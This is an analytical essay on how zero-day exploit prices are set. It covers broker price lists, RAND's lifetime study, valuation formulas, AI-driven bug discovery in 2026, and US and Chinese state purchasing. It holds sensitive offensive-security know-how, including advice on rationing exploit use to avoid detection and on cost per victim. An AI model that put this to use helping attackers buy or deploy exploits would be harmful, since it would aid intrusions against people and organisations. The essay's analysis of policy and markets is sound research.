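For several years, iPhone exploits earned far more than Android ones. In September 2016, Zerodium raised its top iPhone offer to $1.5 million, while its top Android offer was $200,000. Most of the world's smartphones ran Android at the time, so Android exploits would have earned more if price depended only on the number of devices.

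Zerodium's founder, Chaouki Bekrar, explained the price gap in an interview, saying that iPhone chains were either 7.5 times harder to make or in 7.5 times more demand, and that "the reality is a mix of both", as 9to5Mac reported. Reisinger (2016), in *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad*, gave only the part about difficulty. Bekrar's full answer is more useful because it makes clear that the price ratio reflects both factors, and the ratio alone can't show how much is due to each.

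On 3 September 2019, Zerodium's price for Android exploits overtook its price for iPhone exploits. It announced up to $2.5 million for a zero-click Android chain that stays on the phone after a restart, against $2 million for the iPhone equivalent. The number of users doesn't explain the change, because Android's share of the smartphone market was falling, from 77 percent in July 2018 to 70 percent in January 2022, according to MacRumors' *Android's Vast Global Mobile Market Share Shrinks While iOS Continues to Grow* (2022).

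Reports of Zerodium's 2019 price change disagree about which prices moved. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), a memo from the computer security team of the European Union's institutions, says the price of the comparable iPhone exploit fell by $500,000, to $2 million. But CyberScoop's *Zerodium offers $2.5 million for Android zero-days, in keeping with market rates* shows that the cut was to a different item, the one-click iPhone chain, which fell from $1.5 million to $1 million. The zero-click iPhone price had been $2 million since January. PortSwigger's *Zerodium revamps exploit bounty payouts* describes the Android price as a new entry on the list, so the jump from $200,000 in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 overstates how much the price of any one kind of exploit rose.

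The smaller changes that day are in some ways better evidence than the headline. Zerodium raised its offer for a zero-click exploit of iMessage, Apple's messaging service, from $1 million to $1.5 million. In the same announcement, it cut its offer for a one-click iMessage exploit from $1 million to $500,000. Both exploits reach the same people on the same phones, so something other than the number of users moved the prices in opposite directions.

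Bekrar pointed to supply, saying that Google and Samsung had made Android so secure that a full chain was now "very hard and time consuming" to develop, and that zero-click exploits were harder still. AppleInsider's *Exploit resellers report glut of iOS vulnerabilities* described brokers complaining of a "flood" of iPhone exploits. Patrick Wardle, a researcher who specialises in Apple products, told CyberScoop that a falling price meant either more supply or less demand, perhaps because agencies had started to find their own flaws. He guessed it was more supply. He was reasoning from the same price list as everyone else, so this was only an informed guess, but events the following spring gave it a good deal of support.

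### The iPhone glut of 2020

On 13 May 2020, Zerodium announced that it would stop buying three kinds of iPhone exploit for two to three months because of "a high number of submissions", according to the notice reproduced in iMore's *Software bug dealer says it won't buy iOS exploits* (2020). The pause covered exploits that run code through Apple's Safari browser, escape the sandbox, or turn limited access into full control, which are the parts of a one-click chain. Zerodium also said it expected prices to fall for complete one-click chains that did not survive a restart.

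In SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Expects iOS Exploit Prices to Drop as It Announces Surplus*, Bekrar said that demand for iPhone and Android exploits had always been very high, and that supply had been low because the work was hard. Then iPhone submissions rose sharply over a few months, while Android submissions stayed level. Zerodium first cut its iPhone prices and then stopped buying. He thought that more researchers had started looking at the iPhone, and that public jailbreaks, in the older iPhone sense, had made it easier for them to study the phone and find flaws.

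As a buyer, Bekrar had an interest in telling sellers that exploits were plentiful, and he enjoyed disparaging Apple's security. But his company made its living by reselling exploits, so turning them away as a bluff would have been expensive, and SecurityWeek reported that others had also seen iPhone prices drop.

So for two or three months the best-known broker would pay nothing for a working Safari exploit, even though the platform had about as many users as the year before. The targeted-buyer model explains why. The first iPhone exploit gets the agency into the phones of 12 of its 20 targets, and a second gets it into the same 12. The second is only a spare until the first stops working, and a broker that already has plenty of spares has no reason to buy another. A platform's reach determines how much it is worth to a buyer to have at least one working exploit, but a seller is paid only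 for what another exploit adds to those the buyer already has.

The glut did not extend to the most expensive exploits. Zerodium continued to offer $2 million on its website for a zero-click iPhone chain and $2.5 million for an Android one. The many researchers who had started working on the iPhone were evidently finding the easier exploits, and the hardest kind stayed scarce.

### Are firewall exploits too cheap?

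TrendAI considers exploits for firewalls, routers and other edge devices underpriced for the access they give. An attacker who controls such a device can watch the organisation's traffic, collect passwords and move on to other machines, and the usual security software cannot run on it. Yet a remote exploit for an edge device costs $50,000 to $100,000, while a phone exploit can cost millions and, in TrendAI's comparison, gives access to only one device.

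TrendAI also calculates a cost per victim. An attacker who pays $100,000 for an exploit against Ivanti's 33,000 installations and breaks into 100 of them, or 0.3 percent, has paid $1,000 for each. This is the mass-attacker formula worked backwards, and it means the attacker profits if the average victim is worth more than $1,000. The $100,000 is TrendAI's assumption, but a spy agency would find the exploit attractive even at ten times that price.

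The comparison with phones is a bit unfair, because a phone exploit can be used more than once. The hypothetical agency that reached 12 people with its $6 million exploit paid $500,000 per person. That is still 500 times the Ivanti figure, and each Ivanti victim is an entire organisation.

TrendAI also compares Crowdfense's prices with the prizes at Pwn2Own, a contest run by the Zero Day Initiative in which researchers win prizes for breaking into fully updated products and the manufacturers then get the details. Crowdfense, a broker, pays 20 to 40 times as much as the contest for phone exploits, but only two to five times as much for edge-device exploits. TrendAI takes this as confirmation that edge-device exploits are underpriced.

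The edge-device ratio is the weakest part of the case. It comes from home routers, for which the contest's prizes run from $3,000 to $25,000 and Crowdfense offers $50,000. That offer is nearly 17 times the lowest prize, so "two to five" holds only for prizes of $10,000 and above. The contest had no prizes for the Cisco and Fortinet equipment that large organisations use, so there is no ratio for the devices that the argument is mainly about. Even a correct ratio would only compare two kinds of buyer and wouldn't show what access is worth.

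A simple objection to the whole argument is that buyers won't pay what something is worth to them if they can get it for less. Suppose, again for illustration, that a firewall exploit is worth $5 million to an agency, and that ten researchers could each produce one for $50,000. No researcher can hold out for $5 million, because another will sell for less. The price settles not far above $50,000, and the agency keeps nearly all the benefit. TrendAI comes close to saying this when it lists the relative ease of finding flaws among the reasons exploits for edge devices cost less than exploits for phones.

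On this account, a platform's reach raises the maximum buyers would pay, while the difficulty of breaking it raises the minimum sellers can accept and reduces competition among them. The iPhone zero-click chain has both reach and difficulty. The firewall has only reach, as did the Safari exploit in May 2020.

The reply is likely but unproven, because nobody has published what it costs to develop a firewall exploit. Attackers' behaviour fits it. TrendAI reports that groups it links to China quickly used up flaws in Ivanti, Palo Alto and Fortinet products between 2024 and early 2026, as if replacements were easy to find. Nvwa, a Chinese programme that has since closed, offered only $7,000 to $28,000 for an edge-device exploit.

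Instead of buying a zero-day, attackers can also use flaws that the manufacturer has already fixed. Organisations take about 30 days on average to update these devices, because an update means cutting off remote staff. Ivanti fixed one serious flaw in February 2025, and about a month later a group that TrendAI links to China began exploiting it against customers who had not yet installed the fix. A zero-day would also have worked against customers who had installed it, but an attacker with enough unpatched targets has little reason to pay for one.

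TrendAI sells protection for edge devices, so it has a commercial reason to call attention to them. But its main practical point still holds despite the reply. A low price for a firewall exploit shouldn't reassure a company that uses the firewall, because the price mostly reflects how easy the exploit was to make.

### What one criminal market charged

All the prices so far are what brokers offer. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) studied what criminals charged one another for exploits and whether anyone later used them. The market was a closed Russian forum, and getting in took about six months of building a false identity. The study covers 2010 to 2017 and includes 89 exploits, sold in 38 packages, for Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle software. None were zero-days. They used flaws that were already public and worked on computers whose owners had not updated.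 That is a large part of why they were so cheap, at roughly $150 to $8,000 each.

These buyers were mass attackers, so price should follow installed base most closely in this market, but it followed only loosely. Among exploits sold on their own, the average price was about $3,200 for Microsoft Office, $2,400 for Windows and $570 for Adobe's Flash player. All three products ran on a very large share of the same PCs. The averages are imprecise because there were only six to eleven exploits for each product, but it is hard to explain by number of users why Office exploits cost more than five times as much as Flash exploits.

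Allodi then used records from the security company Symantec to check whether attackers had exploited each flaw on a large scale. Of the 78 exploits old enough for a fair test, 66 had seen such use and 12 had not. More expensive packages were less likely to have been used this way. After allowing for the severity of the flaw and how much forum members discussed the package, a doubling of the price was associated with about half the odds of large-scale use. Starting from the average odds of 66 to 12, that would lower the chance from about 85 percent to 73 percent.

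With only 12 unused exploits in the sample, this correlation could change considerably in a larger one. It also has more than one possible explanation. Mass attackers may choose cheap exploits because an expensive one that reaches the same PCs would raise their costs but not their income. Or buyers may have used expensive exploits carefully on a few victims, which Symantec's records would not show because they cover mass attacks, mostly on consumers' Windows machines.

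New exploits arrived slowly, which gives the first explanation some support. In half of cases, it took about six months or more for a new exploit to appear for the same company's software. Allodi suggests that an extra exploit often adds few machines that the attacker could not already reach. The iPhone glut was a similar case among more expensive exploits.

Sellers could also profit from a large installed base by finding more customers. Some rented out kits, which contained about seven exploits on average, for around $700 for a few weeks. A package sold outright cost about $3,000 and usually contained a single exploit. Kit owners could rent the same kit to many criminals at once, so their total income may well have grown with the number of vulnerable PCs even though each customer paid little. Allodi's data include the prices but not the number of rentals, so they don't show how much the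 owners earned.

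## How an exploit's expected lifetime affects the price

In 2020 Zerodium could turn iPhone exploits away because the ones it already held still worked. If Apple had been breaking them every few weeks, the broker would have needed a steady supply of new ones. A buyer has to guess how long an exploit will last, and a different guess can change its value by a factor of four or five.

The main evidence on exploit lifetimes is RAND's 2017 study, which estimated an average of 6.9 years. At least one seller thinks the true figure is closer to one year. Since the study, AI tools have started to find flaws in large numbers, so exploits may not last as long now as they did in RAND's data.

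### RAND's 207 exploits

RAND got its data from a single group of exploit developers, which it calls BUSBY to keep the group anonymous. The data cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. For each one, RAND looked for signs that somebody else had made the flaw public.

By March 2016, other people had published 75 of the flaws, usually along with a fix, and BUSBY had published eight itself. Another 66 were still secret. Thirteen were in products that their makers had abandoned and would never fix. Programmers had unknowingly removed 21 by rewriting the code around them. RAND could not determine the status of the remaining 24.

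An average lifetime is hard to calculate from such data because so many of the exploits were still secret when the data ended. An exploit found in 2013 and still secret in 2016 has lasted at least three years, but its full lifetime is unknown. Leaving out such exploits would make the average too low, because those that last longest are the most likely to still be secret. RAND therefore used survival analysis, which counts each exploit for as long as it was observed. The method comes from medical research, where some patients are still alive when a trial ends.

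RAND applied this method to the 127 exploits that had a known discovery date and were either still secret or published by somebody else. In the first year 26 died, and about 79 percent survived. RAND could follow 96 into a second year, in which 10 died, so about 89 percent survived. Multiplying the two survival rates shows that about 71 percent live for at least two years. Continuing in this way, RAND found that a quarter of exploits die within 1.51 years and half within 5.07 years, while a quarter live past 9.53 years.

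Sixty-four of the 127 exploits had not died, so the survival curve never reached zero. To calculate the mean life, RAND extended the curve by assuming that exploits die at a constant rate, which it estimated at 0.145 a year. The mean is then 1 divided by 0.145, or 6.9 years.

The mean exploit lifetime is 6.9 years, though this figure is often mistaken for the median. The median is 5.07 years, and the mean is higher because a minority of exploits last a very long time. The range of 5.39 to 8.84 years is the margin of error on the mean, although RAND misleadingly describes it as the likely lifetime of any given exploit. On RAND's fitted curve, fewer than one exploit in five would die between those two ages.

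RAND also estimated that outsiders rediscover and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stockpile in a year. This measures something different from the death rate of 0.145. It is the median of yearly figures that varied a lot, and the stockpile included exploits that the survival analysis left out. Someone pricing a new exploit should use 0.145, because it is based on tracking each exploit from its discovery.

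The median exploit in BUSBY took 22 days to build. Times ranged from one day to 955, though 71 percent took a month or less. RAND put the labour cost of a typical exploit at about $30,000, including a month of searching but not searches that found nothing. The time spent building an exploit had no visible effect on how long it lasted, and neither did the platform or the type of flaw, but with only 63 deaths the study could have missed all but large differences. A seller therefore has little basis for promising a long life, which helps explain why buyers prefer to pay in stages.

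### One year or seven

Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reported the main objection to the study when it came out. Logan Brown, chief executive of Exodus Intelligence, which sells zero-days for both defence and attack, said that in his experience the average lifetime was "closer to 1 year", with a minimum of one month and a maximum of three years.

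The two estimates may be closer than they look. A dealer who averages only the exploits he has lost will get a low figure, because he leaves out those still alive. In RAND's own sample, the 63 exploits that died had lasted only about 2.3 years on average, calculated from the number of deaths at each age. Brown did not explain how he reached his figure, so he may not have made this mistake. The policy of his company, Exodus, may also have shortened the lifetimes he saw. According to RAND, the company announced in 2016 that it would report the flaws in its customer feed to vendors after 90 days.

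Brown also told Motherboard that patching and disclosure had become much more common over the previous five years or so. If he was right, an average that includes exploits from 2002 was out of date when RAND published it.

RAND's method has a bias in the other direction. Developers told RAND that most of their exploits die because the vendor changes the code, and that independent rediscovery is less common. But the survival analysis leaves out the 21 exploits that died because of code changes. The mean of 6.9 years measures the time until a flaw becomes public, and an exploit may stop working on the current version well before that. Counting the 21 as deaths would increase the number of deaths by a third and probably lower the mean to five or six years.

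Buyers may also be sold exploits that won't last long. BUSBY bought nine of its exploits from outsiders. By 2016, seven had become public, after an average of 1.4 years, and the other two no longer worked because programmers had rewritten the code behind them. Nine exploits are too few to show that bought exploits have shorter lives, but a seller who expects a flaw to become public or be fixed soon has a good reason to sell it.

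*Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017), an article on how the US government decides which flaws to disclose, raises two other limits of RAND's data. RAND could count only public disclosures, so it could not tell whether a rival government had secretly found the same flaw. It also had no data on theft, which can end an exploit's life at any age. The first limit matters less for price than for policy, because an exploit still works when two governments have it. Theft matters for both, as the theft of Trenchant's exploits showed.

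### From lifetime to value

Ellis argues that a flaw has no intrinsic price and that its value is an expected payoff. A simple formula shows how that payoff depends on lifetime. Suppose an exploit is worth v dollars a year to its owner for as long as it works. Let d be the yearly rate at which exploits die, and r the discount rate, which reflects that money next year is worth less than money now. After t years the chance that the exploit still works is e^(−dt), and a dollar received then is worth e^(−rt) today. Adding up all future years gives

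value = ∫₀^∞ v × e^(−rt) × e^(−dt) dt = v / (r + d)

The death rate works just like extra interest. With v = $1 million and r = 0.10, the formula gives these values:

| Mean life | Death rate d | Value of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 | $83,000 |
| 1 year (Brown) | 1 | $0.9 million |
| 1.4 years (exploits BUSBY bought) | 0.70 | $1.2 million |
| 6.9 years (RAND) | 0.145 | $4.1 million |
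| Never dies | 0 | $10 million |

The difference between RAND's and Brown's lifetime estimates therefore changes the value of this exploit by about $3.2 million. RAND's lifetime is 6.9 times as long as Brown's, but it makes the exploit only 4.5 times as valuable because discounting reduces the value of later years. The discount rate hardly matters for anything that lasts only weeks, as a jailbreak might, so its value is roughly the yearly benefit multiplied by the fraction of a year it survives.

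Assuming a constant death rate somewhat underestimates how many exploits die in their first year. It predicts 13.5 percent, but 26 of RAND's 127 exploits, or 20 percent, died in that time.

A buyer who needs an exploit for only a short time would also pay less than the formula suggests. Some sellers lease exploits instead of selling them, and RAND heard that a typical lease lasts about two years. Over two years, the exploit with RAND's average life is worth $1.6 million and the one with Brown's is worth $0.8 million, so the ratio falls from 4.5 to about 2. One development team told RAND that customers were happy if an exploit lasted 12 months, although the team thought this benchmark was based more on emotion than on operational data. Such buyers would pay little extra for a fifth or sixth year.

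Exploit chains are more fragile than single exploits because a chain fails when any of its parts does. If each part of a three-part chain fails independently at RAND's rate, the chain fails at a rate of 3 × 0.145 = 0.435 a year. Its mean life is 2.3 years, and at $1 million a year it is worth $1.9 million. The owner can repair it by replacing the broken part. A firm that has two of the three parts might pay up to $1.9 million for the third, even if that part is worthless by itself.

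### Why buyers save their best exploits

The first formula treats an exploit's death as something that happens regardless of what the owner does. But each use also gives the target a chance to notice. Suppose each use is worth w and has a chance k of exposing the exploit. The owner certainly gets the first use, gets the second with probability 1 − k, the third with probability (1 − k)², and so on. The expected total is

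w + w(1 − k) + w(1 − k)² + … = w / k

If each use of an exploit is worth $50,000 (w) and has a 1 percent chance of exposing it (k), the owner can expect 100 uses, worth $5 million in total. This is an upper limit, because discounting and the chance that the exploit stops working for other reasons can only reduce its value. If k is 5 percent, the limit is $1 million, so an owner who hides his use of the exploit well can afford to pay much more than one who doesn't.

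The same arithmetic explains why buyers use costly exploits sparingly. If an exploit costs $5 million to replace and each use has a 1 percent chance of forcing the buyer to replace it, each use costs $50,000 on average. An agency would lose money by using the exploit on a target worth $20,000, and would do better to try a stolen password. At the same risk, the Adobe Reader exploit that Hacking Team bought for $80,500 would cost $805 per use, and its owner could be far less selective.

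In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) worked out when an exploit's owner should wait to use it. In their model, the stakes vary from year to year, and the owner knows only the current year's. They illustrate this with a die roll that sets how many points, from 1 to 6, the exploit would earn that year. Suppose the exploit has a 90 percent chance of surviving a year if unused and a 45 percent chance if used, and next year's points are worth 10 percent less than this year's. Using it every year is then worth 5.9 points in total, using it only on a roll of 3 or more is worth 6.5, and using it only on a 6 is worth 3.9.

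The gain from waiting is small here because the best roll is only six times as good as the worst. The stakes in international crises vary more widely, so Axelrod and Iliev also consider a die whose faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 points. With the same survival chances, their formula gives 17.6 points for using the exploit every year and 24.6 for waiting until a 16 or a 32 comes up.

An owner who expects to lose an exploit soon should not wait to use it. In the model, if an unused exploit has only a 10 percent chance of lasting the year, the best policy is to use it at once, however low the stakes. Axelrod and Iliev apply this to Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It relied on four zero-days, so it probably would not have kept working for long, and its makers appear to have used it as soon as they could. Criminals who steal card numbers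 also have no reason to wait, because they earn about the same from month to month.

Nobody has good figures for k. The developers who spoke to RAND did not believe that any of their exploits had died from customers' use, but customers do not tell developers how they use them. Axelrod and Iliev cite an estimate that zero-day attacks last 312 days on average. That is much shorter than RAND's lifetimes, as one would expect if use shortens an exploit's life. But the estimate may be too low, because researchers can time only the attacks that somebody eventually notices.

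### Upkeep

Each time a vendor updates its product, an exploit's developer has to check that the exploit still works and repair it if it doesn't. RAND found that many developers do this even when customers do not require it, and that the burden grows quickly over time. When somebody else's exploit becomes public, developers also have to check whether their own exploits share any of its parts. Ellis quotes Mark Dowd, the founder of Azimuth Security, as saying that people "dramatically underestimate maintenance cost".

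Upkeep costs more for products that change often. RAND's appendix contrasts browsers, which get new code constantly, with routers, which get it much less often. Updates can also reveal a secret flaw, because programmers have to look at old code to revise it. In *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks*, Lohn (2018) used this idea to estimate how easily flaws are found, by measuring how often programmers changed each part of Firefox, Linux and another open-source project over 87 versions. In this model, someone finds an obvious flaw after examining any part of the file it is in, but finds a well-hidden one only after examining the exact lines.

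If upkeep costs m a year, the value of the exploit falls to (v − m) / (r + d). At the $10,000 a month in Williams's support contract, or $120,000 a year, the value of an exploit with RAND's average life falls from $4.1 million to $3.6 million. But an owner who doesn't pay for upkeep will probably lose the exploit sooner. If, hypothetically, it lasts three years without upkeep, it is worth only $2.3 million, so the support contract is well worth its price.

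### AI bug-finding in 2026

The clearest example of how AI could shorten exploit lifetimes comes from the AI company Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Pesoli and colleagues report that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview identified 271 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, and that Mozilla rated 180 of them highly severe. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April 2026. Anyone who held a secret Firefox exploit that spring had a fair chance of losing it. Nobody has published how many exploits the fixes disabled, since the owners would have to admit to having them.

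*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, a September 2026 study by Google Threat Intelligence Group, reports that companies and researchers across the software industry disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August (summarised in Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). If that doubling applied evenly to the flaws that exploit owners hold, RAND's death rate would double to 0.29 a year. The mean life would fall to about 3.4 years, and the value of the $4.1 million exploit would fall to $2.6 million.

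The increase is unlikely to affect all exploits equally. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, many of the disclosures came from a handful of vendors, including the router company Totolink and Oracle. Those disclosures make no difference to someone who owns an iPhone exploit. Attackers have used only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed this year. But AI seems to find the kinds of flaws that exploit buyers want. Half of the flaws that Google's researchers attributed to AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of the rest. The researchers attribute this mostly to what people choose to point AI at, but the effect on an exploit's owner is the same whatever the cause.

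Google's researchers also counted more zero-days in use, an average of 11 a month in 2026 against 8 in 2025. The count could rise even if AI is destroying the supply of secret flaws. Attackers may be using AI to find flaws as well. Owners may also be using exploits they would otherwise have saved, as Axelrod and Iliev's model predicts when owners expect their exploits to stop working soon. Or defenders may have become better at noticing attacks. We cannot tell from the count which explanation is right.

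In *Introducing the Half-Day* (August 2026), Claudia d'Antoine of the security company Margin Research defines a half-day as an exploit that the vendor still doesn't know about, in a product that AI models examine so heavily that the exploit's owner has to assume it will have a shorter life. People in the trade call a flaw an n-day once it is public, so a half-day is already "halfway to n" before anyone sells it. The most popular products are the most likely to be affected, because AI companies have hired many of the best offensive researchers and have good reason to train their models on the most important software. A researcher who finds a flaw with somebody else's AI tool also runs the risk that the tool's owner now knows about it.

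The half-day argument is about what buyers should expect, and it does not depend on a measured fall in lifetimes. Expectations alone can change prices. If buyers start to believe that a product's exploits last one year instead of seven, the most they will pay in the example falls from $4.1 million to $0.9 million, even if the flaws still last as long as before.

Shorter lifetimes might not reduce what sellers earn as a group. A buyer who wants permanent access would need a new exploit every year instead of every 6.9 years, and could pay up to $0.9 million a year, compared with about $0.6 million a year for longer-lived exploits. One team told RAND that it liked its exploits to stop working after about 18 months, because customers then returned to buy more. Prices could rise if AI removes so many of the easier flaws that few people can find those that remain. D'Antoine expects the market to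 swing quickly between too many exploits and too few.

### How slowly fixes arrive

An exploit still works after defenders find the flaw it uses. Someone has to confirm the flaw, write a fix, test it and release it, and then the target has to install it. Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI has made flaws much easier to find, and that the bottleneck is now the people who do the rest. The problem is worst in open-source projects, where AI can multiply the number of reports without adding people to review them. A flaw in such a project may wait in a queue for months, and a secret exploit for it keeps working during that time.

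Exploits can also keep working after a vendor releases a fix. D'Antoine points out that some vendors never fix the version a target uses, so the exploit remains useful but becomes riskier to use. Even when a fix is available, an exploit for an edge device remains useful for about a month because the average customer takes that long to install it.

Attackers have become faster at using this gap. That makes an exploit for a public flaw harder to sell, because buyers will not pay much for something that many others can soon make themselves. Anthropic gave six of its models 18 flaws that vendors had already fixed, and asked for an input for each that would crash the old version but not the fixed one. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 2 of the 18, the later Opus 4.8 on 11, and Mythos Preview on 14, the first in about 12 minutes. A crash is only the first step towards an exploit, but work that used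 to need a specialist now takes less than an hour.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on European cybersecurity law, reports that among flaws attackers went on to use, the median time from publication to first use was about 550 days for those published in 2019–2021 and between 3 and 11 days for those published in 2024–2026. Some of this fall occurs because the data end in July 2026, a problem that also made RAND's average hard to calculate. A flaw published in January 2026 could show a delay of six months at most, and flaws that attackers take longer to use are not yet counted.

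Slow updates increase an exploit's value to its owner by a larger percentage when it stays secret for less time. An extra month of use against targets that have not updated adds about 1 percent to the value of an exploit that stays secret for 6.9 years, but roughly doubles the value of one that stays secret for a month.

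## How governments buy, and what exclusive rights are worth

An exploit usually lasts longer when fewer people use it, so a buyer who wants years of access may pay extra to be its only owner. Most buyers who can afford that are governments. American agencies buy from firms that can also sell elsewhere, while Chinese law removes many of a seller's other options. A low price can therefore have different causes in the two countries.

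### How American agencies buy

The National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic spying agency, had $25.1 million in its 2013 budget for "additional covert purchases of software vulnerabilities". The *Washington Post* reported the figure that year from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The money would have bought about 250 exploits at $100,000 each or 25 at $1 million each, and the budget line doesn't show which price is closer to what the NSA paid. Agencies also make their own exploits. Max Smeets notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* that leaked CIA files listed 14 exploits for Apple's iOS, four of which the agency had bought.

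In 2016 the FBI paid $900,000 to get into a locked iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a catalogue that grades reported prices by the quality of the evidence, traces the figure to a 2021 *Washington Post* article and lists Azimuth Security as the seller. The price was more than three times what the Grugq got for an iPhone exploit in 2012. The FBI said it had bought only the use of the method, not the technical details. Apple had refused to help, so the FBI had few alternatives. The payment is good evidence of how much the FBI valued the phone's contents, but not of what the exploit would have cost another buyer.

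Most purchases are less public. DeSombre Bernsen describes a system that works mainly through large defence contractors such as L3Harris and RTX. A company that bids directly has to pass financial audits, meet security rules and often employ people with security clearances, which foreigners generally cannot hold. Small teams and foreign researchers still write many of the exploits and sell them through middlemen.

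People in the trade told Roberts and colleagues that each broker in such a chain typically adds 10 to 15 percent. At 15 percent, three brokers would raise the price of a $100,000 exploit to $152,000. It would take 15 brokers to reach $750,000, the lower end of what a former White House official thought the final customer might pay for such an exploit. Nobody suggests the chains are that long. The largest mark-ups must have other causes, such as a middleman who buys outright from a seller who doesn't know the market, or a contractor who does more work on the exploit before reselling it.

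The agencies' secrecy adds to the cost. Some won't tell vendors which products they want to break into, so vendors may spend months on exploits that the agency never meant to buy. Others have bought a company's whole catalogue to hide their interest in one item, though DeSombre Bernsen thinks rising prices have made this less common. Agencies also want extensive reliability tests, sometimes run by one of the seller's competitors. An exploit can stop working in the meantime. At the rate RAND estimated, about 7 percent of exploits would stop working during a six-month delay. If exploits last only a year on average, 39 percent would.

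Several vendors told DeSombre Bernsen that agencies object when a vendor shares an exploit with another customer, even another part of the government. Agencies rarely buy jointly, because moving money between them takes too long. The United States may therefore pay for the same exploit more than once.

An agency that buys a single exploit also has to submit it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several agencies decide whether to keep the flaw secret or tell the vendor. Waivers exist for urgent cases. The buyer runs some risk that its own government will make the exploit worthless, which should reduce what it is willing to pay. The FBI avoided this risk with the iPhone exploit it bought, because it had no technical details to submit.

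### China's compulsory supply

In China, the state gets many software flaws without buying them. Since 2021, every software company operating in the country, including foreign ones, has had to report the flaws it discovers to the government within 48 hours. The government encourages companies to include code that demonstrates the flaw. In 2021, an Alibaba engineer found a serious flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software, and told the American foundation that maintains it instead of telling Chinese regulators. The regulators suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba for six months.

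Hacking contests supply more flaws. A 2018 regulation effectively barred Chinese researchers from competing abroad and required contestants at home to report their findings to the police ministry. Chinese participation in Pwn2Own fell to zero, and a domestic contest, the Tianfu Cup, started the same year. Insurance Journal (2025) cites Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, who said the state used flaws from such contests in its operations. It also cites a 2019 Google report that a flaw from the first Tianfu Cup closely resembled one used in a hacking campaign against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China.

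These rules can lower an exploit's price without changing its value to the buyer or the work it took to make, because the least a seller will accept depends on the next best offer. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an exploit is worth $1 million to an agency and that a foreign broker would pay $400,000 for it. A seller free to sell to either will want at least $400,000. If the law rules out the foreign sale and the only alternative is a $10,000 bounty, the agency can get the exploit for $15,000. Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony, and DeSombre Bernsen reports that the Chinese government uses this kind of buying power to keep prices down.

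The low prices on an old list from the Chinese programme Nvwa may not be an effect of the 48-hour rule. Nvwa's highest offer for an edge-device exploit was little more than a quarter of Crowdfense's in 2024, but the list may date from 2020, when Nvwa was advertising for sellers on social media and the rule did not yet exist. Some of the gap may reflect the difference in dates. TrendAI treats the programme as part of China's state-directed market and says that rule changes have since removed most such programmes from public view.

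The state's control over sellers is also incomplete. Chinese researchers accounted for 27 percent of the flaws reported to the bounty programmes of Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android between 2017 and 2023. American researchers told DeSombre Bernsen that China's security services probably tolerate this to keep talented people who want international recognition. In the longer run the government also has to make the work worth doing, partly by funding contests, university training and contracts with small companies. A Chinese exploit therefore costs the state more than its price.

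Compulsory reports give the state a head start of perhaps only a few weeks, because a company that reports a flaw in its own product is probably already working on a fix. But China makes unusually good use of short periods. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees described a system in which elite teams use a flaw first and less skilled groups get it once somebody else has discovered it. In early January 2021 a Chinese group was already exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email server when a researcher reported it to Microsoft. Other Chinese groups joined in before Microsoft released a fix on 2 March, and mass exploitation began the next day. A state that controls all the groups can share an exploit among them without paying for it again, whereas American agencies often buy separately.

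### Paying for results

Some Chinese agencies pay contractors for access to email accounts instead of buying exploits. The contractor i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 per email account and listed more than 50 clients on its website, many of them provincial and city police bureaus.

When an agency pays per account, the contractor chooses the method and bears the cost of failure. If an exploit costs $100,000, the contractor needs two successful break-ins to cover the cost at $75,000 per account, and ten at $10,000. For a single account, a convincing fake email that gets the owner to reveal a password is a much better choice. The price per account therefore limits what the contractor will pay for an exploit:

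most it will pay = accounts the exploit opens that cheaper methods would not × price per account

Suppose a contractor is paid $50,000 for each account it opens, and an exploit opens 20 accounts. If fake emails would have opened 16 of them anyway, the exploit is worth 4 × $50,000 = $200,000 to the contractor, ignoring the cost of the emails. The total income of $1 million would overstate its value fivefold.

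The FBI also paid for a result, and it paid 12 to 90 times what i-Soon charged for an email account. i-Soon could use any method that worked, including tricking the account's owner. The attacker who had used the San Bernardino phone was dead and could not be tricked, so the FBI needed a way past the phone's lock.

### Arrow's paradox

An exploit is information, so its owner can copy it at no cost and sell it many times. It also loses most of its value once the vendor learns of it and users install the fix. A jailbreak is information too, often just a piece of text.

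In 1962 the American economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer cannot judge what information is worth without seeing it, and once he has seen it he no longer needs to pay. *Revenue Maximizing Markets for Zero-Day Exploits* (Guo, Hata and Babar, 2020) explains that this is more of a problem for attackers than for vendors. A seller can safely describe what an exploit does, for example that it takes full control of a Windows computer remotely. That is enough for the vendor, because a zero-day is by definition new to the vendor. A spy agency might already own the same exploit, and it can find out only by looking at the details.

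Brokers deal with this through testing periods and reputation. Guo and colleagues propose an auction in which the seller shows attackers everything before they bid and relies on a threat to make them pay.

### An auction for silence

In the model, one seller has one exploit, which works for a fixed period unless the vendor learns of it sooner. Attackers, such as police forces and spy agencies, benefit for as long as the exploit works. Defenders, usually only the vendor, benefit from the time after it stops working. The seller gives the attackers all the details but tells the defenders only what the exploit can do. Everyone then bids, and the bids decide when the seller tells the vendor. Higher bids from attackers delay disclosure, and higher bids from defenders bring it forward.

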